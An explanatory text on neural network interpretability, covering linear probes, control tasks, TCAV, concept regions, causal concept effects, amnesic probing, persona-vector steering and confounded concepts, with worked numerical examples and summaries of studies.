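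The probes predicted many concepts well, and often better from the activations than from the network's input. This comparison matters because the board position determines whether there is a passed pawn, so a probe might be able to work it out from the board alone. If the probe does better with the activations, the network has done some of the work. McGrath and colleagues also probed earlier versions of the network, saved during training, and found that many concepts appeared at about the same early point. A second training run gave very similar results. The predictions were not perfect, though, and the researchers stress that their probes measure correlation and not causation. (A later project, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), went in the opposite direction by extracting new concepts from AlphaZero for four grandmasters to study.)

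A medical example shows why the comparison with the input matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, trained a network on data from 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict which of them would die of it. Doctors summarise the risk that the cancer will spread as a grade from 1 to 5, which was neither an input nor a label. Linear probes on the network's second-to-last layer recognised the grades with 90 to 100% accuracy, and Crabbé and van der Schaar concluded that the network had implicitly discovered them. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that describe the tumour, and the network received both as inputs. A probe given these scores alone might do almost as well. If so, the result would show only that the network had preserved the scores.

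### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe can succeed on its training pictures for purely geometric reasons. If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate them into two groups in every possible way. With four points, a straight line can't produce every grouping. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, it can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. It can produce 14 of the 16 ways to assign the four corners to two groups.

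Cover's theorem gives the general rule. For $n$ points without any special alignment in a space of $d$ dimensions, the share of all possible divisions that a linear boundary can produce is

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

A linear probe treats each picture as a point, with one dimension for each activation in the layer, and looks for a flat boundary between the pictures that have a concept and those that don't. There are many ways to label 100 pictures as having or lacking a concept. If the points are in general position, a probe can perfectly fit less than 1 in 10,000 of these labelings for a layer with 30 activations, exactly half for 49, and all of them for 99 or more. Most layers have far more than 99 activations.

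Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, confirmed this on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. They trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "building" and "dog", each with 50 pictures that showed the concept and 50 that did not. All the probes separated their training pictures perfectly. They averaged 81% accuracy on new pictures, well above guessing, so they had generally found something real. But they may have found something other than the intended concept, because probes trained without any examples of it did almost as well by detecting things that tend to accompany it.

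A probe may accurately detect the right concept because of its own training rather than the network's. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. Their example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe receives the activations for a word in a sentence and chooses one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun".

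A control task uses the same words and tags, but each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it everywhere. "Dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. There is no grammar to discover, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Shuffling the labels of individual pictures, as in the permutation test that Pfau and colleagues proposed for TCAV, is different because a probe trained on those labels learns nothing that carries over to new pictures.

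Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using a linear probe and a more flexible probe with one hidden layer. They also tested a network whose layers for processing context had random weights. The results for part-of-speech tagging, in percentage points, were:

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Flexible probe: accuracy | Flexible probe: selectivity |
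|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the two probes are almost equally accurate at the real task, but the flexible one also gets 92.8% on the control task, compared with 71.2% for the linear one. The flexible probe's 97.3% on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang limited that probe's hidden layer to 10 units, its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points.

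The probe's 97% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo learned grammar from context, because random weights give 96.3%. The network with random weights still received ELMo's trained representations of individual words, and the word alone often determines the tag. Training made more difference to a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. The simplest probe got 79.9% on that task with random weights and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer. A user who finds an accurate probe for stripes could make the same comparison by training a second probe on a copy of the classifier with random weights. If the second probe also detects stripes accurately, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the classifier learned about stripes.

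A control works best when it targets the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's activations from one point in its written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early points succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. To test for this, one of the controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

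Control tasks are supposed to measure what the probe learns by itself, on the assumption that a network's activations cannot contain random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its new kind of probe got 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The random label depends only on the word's identity, which the activations do contain. Hewitt and Liang's own results support part of this objection, since selectivity differs between ELMo's two layers even with the same kind of probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

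Selectivity is therefore more reliable for comparing two probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or networks. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe used the intended property or something else. Low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the concept is absent.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence too

If a linear probe cannot find stripes, the network may not represent them, but it may also represent them in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose that a layer has two activations and that the photographs of each animal cluster around one corner of a square:

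| Animal | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (0, 0) | Yes |
| Zebra | (2, 2) | Yes |
| Lion | (2, 0) | No |
| Cow | (0, 2) | No |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear classifier can recognise each animal. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The average of the two striped clusters is (1, 1), and so is the average of the other two. Subtracting one average from the other, the simplest way to compute a CAV, gives (0, 0), which has no direction. Yet anyone looking at the four clusters could easily tell which photographs show stripes.

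Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region, which may consist of several separate areas. They start from a measure of closeness, $\kappa$, between two sets of activations. For a new picture with activations $h$, they compute

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_n^{-})$$

where $h_n^{+}$ are the activations of the $N$ examples with the concept and $h_n^{-}$ those of the $N$ examples without it. A positive $\rho$ means that the picture is closer, on average, to examples with the concept. With $\kappa = e^{-D^2/4}$, where $D$ is the distance between the two points, and one example at each corner, a new tiger at (0, 0) gets

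$$\rho = \frac{1 + 0.135}{2} - \frac{0.368 + 0.368}{2} \approx 0.20$$

A zebra also gets 0.20, and a lion or a cow gets −0.20, so the sign of $\rho$ sorts all four animals correctly. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar define the region with a support vector classifier, which uses only some of the examples and is faster to apply when there are many examples.

They compared these regions with linear probes on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with and 200 without each concept. The regions were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in the deeper layers. Those layers have fewer activations, which by Cover's theorem makes a linear separation harder to find. In such cases, an inaccurate linear probe was not a sign that the network lacked the concept.

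The paper also proposes replacing the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept region. This share had a correlation of 0.86 to 1.00 with the true share of examples that show the concept, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the TCAV score. For example, TCAV gave American crows a high score for yellow wings. But the comparison is unfair to TCAV, which measures whether moving towards a concept raises the class score, not how often the concept is present. The new score does not use the class score, so it could show that most zebra photographs have stripes but not whether stripes affect the answer "zebra".

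A more flexible probe also brings back the problem that Hewitt and Liang identified, because it can learn more of the concept by itself. A flexible enough probe will find concepts that the network did little to represent. But a linear probe may miss a concept that the network does represent, so it seems sensible to start with a linear probe and, if it fails, to try a flexible one alongside an identical probe on an untrained copy of the network. If both flexible probes fail, the concept may still be present in another layer, or the examples may be too few or too varied.

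### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explanations often assume that a network first recognises simple things, such as a bed, and then uses them to recognise complex ones, such as a bedroom. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) reasoned that this is doubtful if the bed is harder to learn than the bedroom. To test whether concepts are harder to learn than classes, they trained linear models to detect the concepts in Broden, an annotated image collection, from the activations of an ImageNet classifier, and compared the results with how well a scene classifier recognised its 365 classes.

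The measure was normalised average precision. Average precision is high when the pictures that show a concept come at the top of a ranking by the model's confidence. Normalising it corrects for some concepts being much more common than others. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as visual attributes and 65.9% for the species.

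Ramaswamy and colleagues then looked at how a method called IBD explained the predictions for ten randomly chosen scenes. IBD breaks each prediction down into a weighted sum of concepts, and they took the five with the largest weights. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but all five of its concepts were harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The same was true of "kitchen", and each of the other eight scenes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. They infer that such explanations may be incorrect and may reflect correlations instead of causes. They argue that a concept must be easy to learn to belong in a correct explanation, though this alone is not enough, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

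The test is a useful warning about screen doors, but "necessary" is too strong. A network can combine several unreliable clues into a more reliable answer. Suppose it has five independent clues to whether a room is a bathroom, each right 70% of the time. If it goes with the majority, it will be right about 84% of the time. The class is then easier to recognise than any of the clues, yet the answer depends on all of them. Similarly, a network that often misses toilets might still rely on them when it detects them.

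The comparison between concepts and classes was also uneven. Training had adjusted all the scene classifier's layers to its 365 labels, whereas the concept models were linear and used activations from a network trained for something else. (Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried activations from a scene classifier and found no significant difference.) A low score for "bathtub" might therefore mean that the concept is hard to learn, that Broden has too few good examples of it, or that the network represents it in a way that a linear model cannot detect. The researchers point out that they tested each explanation method in only one setting because they lacked suitable datasets.

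## Whether the network uses the concept it represents

An accurate probe for stripes, checked against the right controls, shows that a layer's activations contain information about stripes. The rest of the network may still not use that information to compute the zebra score. To find out, one has to change something and see whether the output changes.

### Represented and used

A layer represents a concept if a probe can predict the concept from that layer's activations better than it could by guessing. The network uses the concept in that layer if changing the concept there, and nothing else, changes the output. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$, $h$ the rest of the network, and $e_C$ an edit that changes only concept $C$. The network uses $C$ if, for typical inputs,

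$$h(e_C(f_l(x))) \neq h(f_l(x))$$

Nobody knows exactly which part of the activations represents stripes, so every practical test uses an imperfect edit $e_C$.

A layer can represent a concept that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The activation $a_1$ depends on body shape, and $a_2$ is 5 for striped animals and 1 for all others. If the zebra score is $3a_1$, a probe can detect stripes perfectly from $a_2$, but changing $a_2$ from 5 to 1 does not change the score.

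A network can also use a concept that a probe on its last layer cannot find. Imagine a network that receives two strings of letters, each starting with *a* or *b*, and answers whether they start with the same letter. Changing the first letter of one string reverses the answer, so the network uses that letter. But it may use the letter in an earlier layer and keep only "same" or "different" in the last one. In that case, if all four combinations of first letters are equally common, no probe on the last layer can recover the first string's starting letter better than chance.

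### Tense in a network that had no use for it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network represents properties that its task does not require. They started with 392,702 pairs of English sentences, for which the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Telling past from present does not help a network trained on these pairs, because both main verbs are always in the past tense.

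The researchers trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the full collection, then trained probes to recognise the tense of other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it had been trained on a mixed sample. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results were similar for singular and plural subjects and objects.

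Most of this information came from outside the task. The networks started with word vectors, which are lists of numbers for each word, from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network trained on the whole collection, but it stayed above 50% even for past-tense training. In an artificial task with strings of letters, they inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, so it was unrelated to the right answer. A probe could still tell which strings contained it, though less well when the network had fewer units.

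The past-tense data probably contained some errors, since the automatic rules for selecting it matched an existing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time. The experiment also shows that the networks had no reason to use tense, but not that they ignored it. To test whether they did, Ravichander and colleagues would have had to change the tense represented in the activations and check whether the answers changed.

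### What a directional derivative establishes

TCAV goes further than a probe because it measures how the class score responds to a very small step along the CAV. A positive directional derivative shows only that such a small step would cause the later layers to raise the score.

A nonzero derivative along a direction does not show that real inputs differ along it. Suppose the zebra score is $3a_1 + 2a_3$, and $a_3$ is 4 for every photograph of an animal. The derivative along $a_3$ is 2, yet $a_3$ has never helped to tell a zebra from a horse. A CAV separates two sets of real pictures, so at least some real inputs differ along its direction. But those pictures may show fabrics and shirts, and animal photographs may hardly vary along that direction.

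The derivative also does not show that the direction represents the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a vector called "striped" may encode "striped" and "red" together, and the TCAV score would then combine the effects of both.

A derivative can also be zero for a concept that the network uses. Suppose the zebra score equals the amount of striping, $a_2$, up to 5, and stays at 5 for higher values of $a_2$. For a photograph with $a_2 = 7$, a small change in $a_2$ doesn't affect the score, so the derivative is zero. But removing the stripes, so that $a_2$ falls to 1, would lower the score from 5 to 1.

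### Changing the concept in the input

The most direct test is to edit the picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier's output $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE} = E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

$E$ is the average over pictures, and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to every picture while changing nothing else. The correlational counterpart, $E[f \mid C=1] - E[f \mid C=0]$, compares pictures that already have the concept with pictures that lack it.

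A network's output can be correlated with a concept the network doesn't use. Suppose there are 100 horizontal and 100 vertical bars, where 60 of the horizontal bars and 40 of the vertical ones are red and the rest are green. A classifier outputs 1 for horizontal and 0 for vertical, and ignores colour. Its average output is 0.6 for red bars, because 60 of the 100 are horizontal, and 0.4 for green bars. If all 200 bars were painted the same colour, the average output would be 0.5, whether that colour was red or green.

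| Comparison | Average output, red | Average output, green | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars as they are | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Every bar repainted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The effect of colour is 0.2 when estimated from correlation and zero when estimated causally. Goyal and colleagues trained a real classifier on bars in these proportions and got 0.21 for the correlational estimate and 0.00 for the causal one. The TCAV score for colour was 0.76.

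They then made 99% of the horizontal bars red and only 1% of the vertical ones. The causal effect of colour rose to 0.58, so this classifier did rely on colour, and the correlational difference was 1.00. But a classifier that ignored colour and got every bar right would have had a difference of 0.98, so the correlational difference is almost no help in telling whether a classifier uses colour. The TCAV score was also 1.00. In another run, with proportions of 90% and 10%, the TCAV score was again 1.0, even though changing the colour didn't change the classifier's prediction. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class caused the misleading score. A score of 1.0 is compatible with a tiny effect, but a user who concluded from it that colour mattered would have been wrong.

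Painting a bar is easy, but measuring the effect of "male" on the label "doctor" would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a generative model, a network that produces images from a description of their concepts. They generate many pairs of images, changing only one concept's setting within each pair, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two images.

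To check this, they pasted an object, such as a dog, into photographs of bathrooms and showers, so that they knew the true effect. With the object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the true effect was 0.69 and the generated pairs gave 0.65. A variant that edits an existing photograph gave only 0.35, and on one set of bars it gave 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. The generative model can also learn the correlations it should remove, for example by adding a car whenever it draws a bicycle. The definition assumes that one can change a concept on its own, which is impossible when two concepts exclude each other.

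### Removing the concept from the activations

If nobody can edit the input convincingly, one can edit the activations instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and measure how much worse the network performs. They first train a linear probe for the property. They then subtract from each list of activations $a$ the part that lies along the probe's direction $v$, which has length 1:

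$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

In the earlier example with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the striped pictures clustered around (5, 7) and the random ones around (2, 3). For the first centre, $a \cdot v$ is 8.6, so $a' = (5 - 5.16,\ 7 - 6.88) = (-0.16, 0.12)$. For the second, $a \cdot v$ is 3.6 and $a'$ is also $(-0.16, 0.12)$, so the two centres now coincide. Real activations usually contain other directions that also reveal the property, so Elazar and colleagues train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer.

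They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed equally many random directions. The results, in per cent, include:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
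| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information does not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing the part of speech lowers that accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control does. When Elazar and colleagues then supplied the part of speech separately and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to 97.3%, which suggests that they had removed little else that mattered. The loss varied widely by part of speech. In a version of the test with hidden words, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "a", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

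The result for grammatical relations is much less informative than it looks, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

The phrase result also needs qualifying, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

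Accuracy may drop because the removal also took out a related property, and it may hold steady because the removal was incomplete. Elazar and colleagues note that their method removes only what a linear probe can detect. When they removed the part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

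### Persona vectors

One can also add a concept instead of removing it. In language models this is called steering, and the concept is often a character trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to turn a description of such a trait into a direction in the activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

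The method starts from a description of a trait in a sentence or two, such as "evil" as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. From this, the researchers derive instructions to show the trait and instructions to avoid it. The model answers 20 questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, under five wordings of each instruction. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that miss either threshold. They average the activations of one layer over the words of each remaining answer. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the two groups' averages. This is the simplest way to compute a CAV, except that the model writes the examples.

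To test for use, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to that layer while the model answers new, neutral questions:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

If the answers then show more of the trait, the later layers respond to the direction. Unlike a directional derivative, this test takes a finite step along the direction and produces text that anyone can read.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that steering worked best in the middle to late layers. They also used the vectors to monitor how training changed a model's character and to filter out unsafe training data. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses a trait, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using this to correct unwanted changes after training.

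*PERSONA* (2026) extended these results by steering a model toward each pole of five standard personality dimensions. Three judge models each rated the traits as more strongly expressed as $\alpha$ increased, up to a ceiling. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at successive stages of a model's training. They found usable vectors after just 0.22% of its initial training on text, and these also steered the finished model. The model therefore seems to acquire such directions long before developers train it to behave as an assistant.

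A weak response to steering is harder to interpret. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two models. They call a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 and steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models, and steering raised their scores by only 2 to 4 points on average. The models may still use those directions, since scores near the maximum have little room to rise. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues only added it. For one model, they could not build a vector for "evil" in the usual way because the model refused to write the examples.

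*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures the response using a judge's ratings, the projection of the activations onto the vector, and the choices a model makes in economic games, such as how many dollars to share. Of these, the choices are the most useful evidence that the network uses the concept. Adding the vector to the activations can by itself raise the projection.

### What an intervention leaves open

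Even when steering works, the vector may not represent the trait it is named after. In the first example of this section, where the score was $3a_1$, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 5) raises the score by 3, so we can't tell from the output which direction is the right one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem for five traits in two language models, where vectors that pointed in clearly different directions changed behaviour in equivalent ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early vectors are a milder example. They steer the finished model, even though the earliest have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of roughly 73 degrees) to the vector from the end of initial training.

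A vector may also affect behavior other than the trait it represents. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Steering away from unwanted traits usually made the models safer, but strong steering against hallucination reduced the coherence of a Llama model's answers to 40%. Each result came from a single run.

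Such breakdowns point to another difficulty with steering, which can produce activations that no real input would. The later layers learned to process the activations that occur in training, and their response to anything else may reveal little about how they normally work. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its theory on the assumption that larger steps take activations further from this normal range and make the output less reliable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides some evidence for this. When natural activations lay along a curve, steering in a straight line produced predictions far from the intended ones, and steering along the curve produced closer ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also steers along the curved surface where natural activations lie.

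Researchers can at least measure how far an edit moves activations from the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and a length between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, close to the variation between natural inputs. This rules out gross distortion, but an activation with a normal length and an almost normal direction could still be a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

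Other steering vectors fail this kind of check. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. They gave the model prompts with wrongly paired examples and used the vector to restore the correct behaviour. The effective vectors were much larger than the natural difference in activations between a prompt with wrong pairs and one with correct pairs, 77 times as large in one model and 26 times in the other. Vectors scaled down to the natural size had little effect. Replacing one layer's activation with the one from the correct prompt also had little effect, which suggests that the vectors worked without recreating the state that the model normally reaches in that layer. Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, chosen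 because steering worked well there, and did not test persona vectors.

The same paper describes an edit that passes a much stricter test. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed part of the current state in the activations but left the written text alone. When the change should affect the next state, the model continued from the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they also changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit did more than push the model towards a particular answer.

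This test needs a known rule for what should follow from the edited value, and sycophancy has no such rule. An image classifier does allow a rough equivalent. If an edit removes stripes, it should shift the network's classification of a zebra toward horse and its classification of a tiger toward lion. An edit that only lowers the zebra score would not shift the tiger toward lion.

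## Confounded concepts

Steering, removal and TCAV all depend on a vector that somebody has named "sycophancy" or "stripes". The name comes from the examples, but the examples may also share another property. The concept is confounded if the vector represents that other property or a mixture of the two. The result can then be the network's response to the wrong property, even if every step of the calculation is correct.

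Three things can confound a vector for stripes. The example pictures may share a background, so that a probe can tell zebras on grassland from random photographs by detecting grass. Stripes may have appeared with another concept in the network's training data, which can lead the network to represent both along similar directions. The negative pictures can also confound the vector, because a probe learns the difference between two sets of pictures. If the positives are striped shirts and the negatives are landscapes, the vector points from landscapes to clothing as well as from plain to striped. A user can fix a shared background or a poor negative set by choosing better pictures, but this doesn't change what the network learned in training.

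### Probes that never saw the concept

A probe can be accurate because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call such a property spuriously correlated with the concept if it helps to predict the concept but the concept doesn't require it. Roads, for example, are spuriously correlated with cars.

They tested how well a probe could detect a concept by learning only such properties. For the concept "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on ResNet50's activations for 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more photographs without horses until it had wrongly detected a horse in 50 of them. They trained a second probe with these 50 false positives as positive examples and the original 50 horseless photographs as negatives, so none of its training photographs contained a horse. Both probes then classified the same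 200 new photographs, half of which showed horses.

Averaged over all 148 concepts, the false-positive probes were right 74% of the time, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The mean cosine similarity between a concept's ordinary vector and its false-positive vector, which was made without that concept, was 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary vectors for sink and toilet had a similarity of 0.44, and those for countertop and toilet, the most similar pair of different concepts, had a similarity of 0.54.

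Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The 74% accuracy is good evidence for this, but the 0.62 similarity is weaker evidence because the procedure produces some of it. The second probe's positives are pictures that the first vector ranked highly, and both probes use the same negatives. Some false positives also shared more than a background with the concept. Those for "car" showed roads and buildings, but those for "dog" showed other animals. A probe that responds to fur has learned part of what a dog looks like, even if it can't distinguish a dog from a cat.

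A second test avoids these difficulties. The researchers cut the objects out of the test photographs and pasted them onto random backgrounds, which is roughly like testing a horse probe on horses at the beach. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The resulting pictures look unnatural, and some of the objects were small, so the backgrounds may not account for the whole drop. But a probe that had learned mainly about horses should have kept more of its accuracy.

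The false-positive vector also suggests a correction. If it represents the surroundings of a concept, one can subtract its share from the ordinary vector:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v_{\text{clf}} - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v_{\text{clf}})\,v_{\text{fp}}$$

Here $v_{\text{clf}}$ is the ordinary vector and $v_{\text{fp}}$ the false-positive one, both of length 1. Suppose a layer has one neuron for cars and one for roads, and the ordinary vector for "car" is (0.8, 0.6). If the false-positive vector is (0, 1), purely road, the dot product of the two is 0.6 and the cured vector is (0.8, 0), which responds only to cars. But photographs that fool a car probe may show lorries, which probably activate the car neuron as well. If the false-positive vector is therefore (0.28, 0.96), the dot product is 0.8 and the cured vector is about (0.58, −0.17). The correction has gone too far, because a road now counts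 as evidence against a car.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues judged the result by generating images to match each vector. The images for the ordinary "car" vector contained vegetation and stretches of road, which were much fainter in the images for the corrected vector. The researchers consider the method promising but say that simply retraining the probe with harder negatives might work better.

The same researchers also found that ordinary vectors retain some of the intended meaning. More than 100 of ResNet50's 1,000 labels are breeds of dog. The researchers used photographs of dogs to compute the TCAV score of the "dog" vector for every label. The score was about 70% for the breeds and close to 50% for most other labels. A vector that represented only lawns and sofas would be unlikely to give this result, though one that represented collars and leads might. In several late layers, however,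 the breeds did not stand out.

The property that the examples share may even be the class under study. If every striped example is a zebra, the vector partly means "zebra", and a high TCAV score for zebras reveals little about stripes. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a version of this problem with a skin cancer classifier. No training picture contained the dark frame of a microscope lens. They added this artefact to test pictures, increasingly often to those of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe assigned the artefact increasing importance, up to 12% of the total for 18 concepts and classes. Scores based on CAVs were high throughout and changed erratically.

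Rane and colleagues count these scores as false positives because the network could not have learned to rely on something absent from its training data. This reasoning is slightly too strong, since such an object can still affect a network's output, as the new flood sign might. But the network was the same in every test, so the rise in the probe's score can only have come from the test pictures.

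### Red triangles

When the network has learned to associate two concepts, even varied and well-chosen examples may give a vector that represents both. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. By their definition, the vector $v$ for red is entangled with the concept of a triangle if

$$a^{+} \cdot v > a^{-} \cdot v$$

for the activations $a^{+}$ of every picture with a triangle and the activations $a^{-}$ of every picture without one. In other words, the vector for red also separates triangles from everything else. A single exception breaks the condition, so in practice the researchers measure the cosine similarity between CAVs instead.

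They tested this on Elements, a collection of artificial pictures in which they control the colour, shape, texture, size and position of several objects per picture. They trained one network on each of three versions of it. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity. In the second, every red object was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours, and the CAVs' similarity was slightly positive. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as different CAVs for the same concept.

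Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. An object in Elements has only one colour, so the network can use red as evidence against blue and green. A CAV for red then also represents "not blue and not green", and a high TCAV score for red might come from the network's response to the absence of blue.

Next, the researchers computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. For the network trained on the first version, only stripes and triangle had high scores in several layers. For the network trained on the second version, red also had high scores. Yet this network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network probably does not use red, and that red scored high only because its vector resembled the one for triangle.

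The perfect record supports this less than it seems to. If some of the triangles had other colours, it suggests that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle. But in the second version red is a reliable sign of a triangle, so a network could treat it as extra evidence without missing any striped triangles. Relying too much on red would be more likely to cause false alarms among the other 2,626 test pictures, for instance when a plain red triangle appears next to a striped square. Repainting the triangles, as Goyal and colleagues did with coloured bars, would settle whether the network uses red.

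A user with real photographs faces the same uncertainty and also doesn't know how the training data were produced. One partial check is to compute the CAV for red from red squares and red circles. If that vector still resembles the one for triangle, the association is in the network and not just in the example pictures.

### The negative set in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues also studied a medical case, modelled on an earlier study that used CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis. They trained ResNet50 to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. Its area under the curve was 0.91, meaning it would rank a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 91% of the time. They then tested 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled in another collection, such as regular and irregular streaks or blood vessels. They also labelled three suspected confounders themselves: rulers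 in the picture, dark corners and dark borders, none of which is related to the disease.

The probes for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negatives were random photographs of lesions. The researchers switched to negatives that experts had labelled "absent", meaning that the lesion had no streaks or vessels of either kind, and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. The probes for the confounders reached 80 to 90%, probably because a ruler is easier to detect than an irregular streak. A user who trusted the most accurate probes would therefore trust the ones for the confounders.

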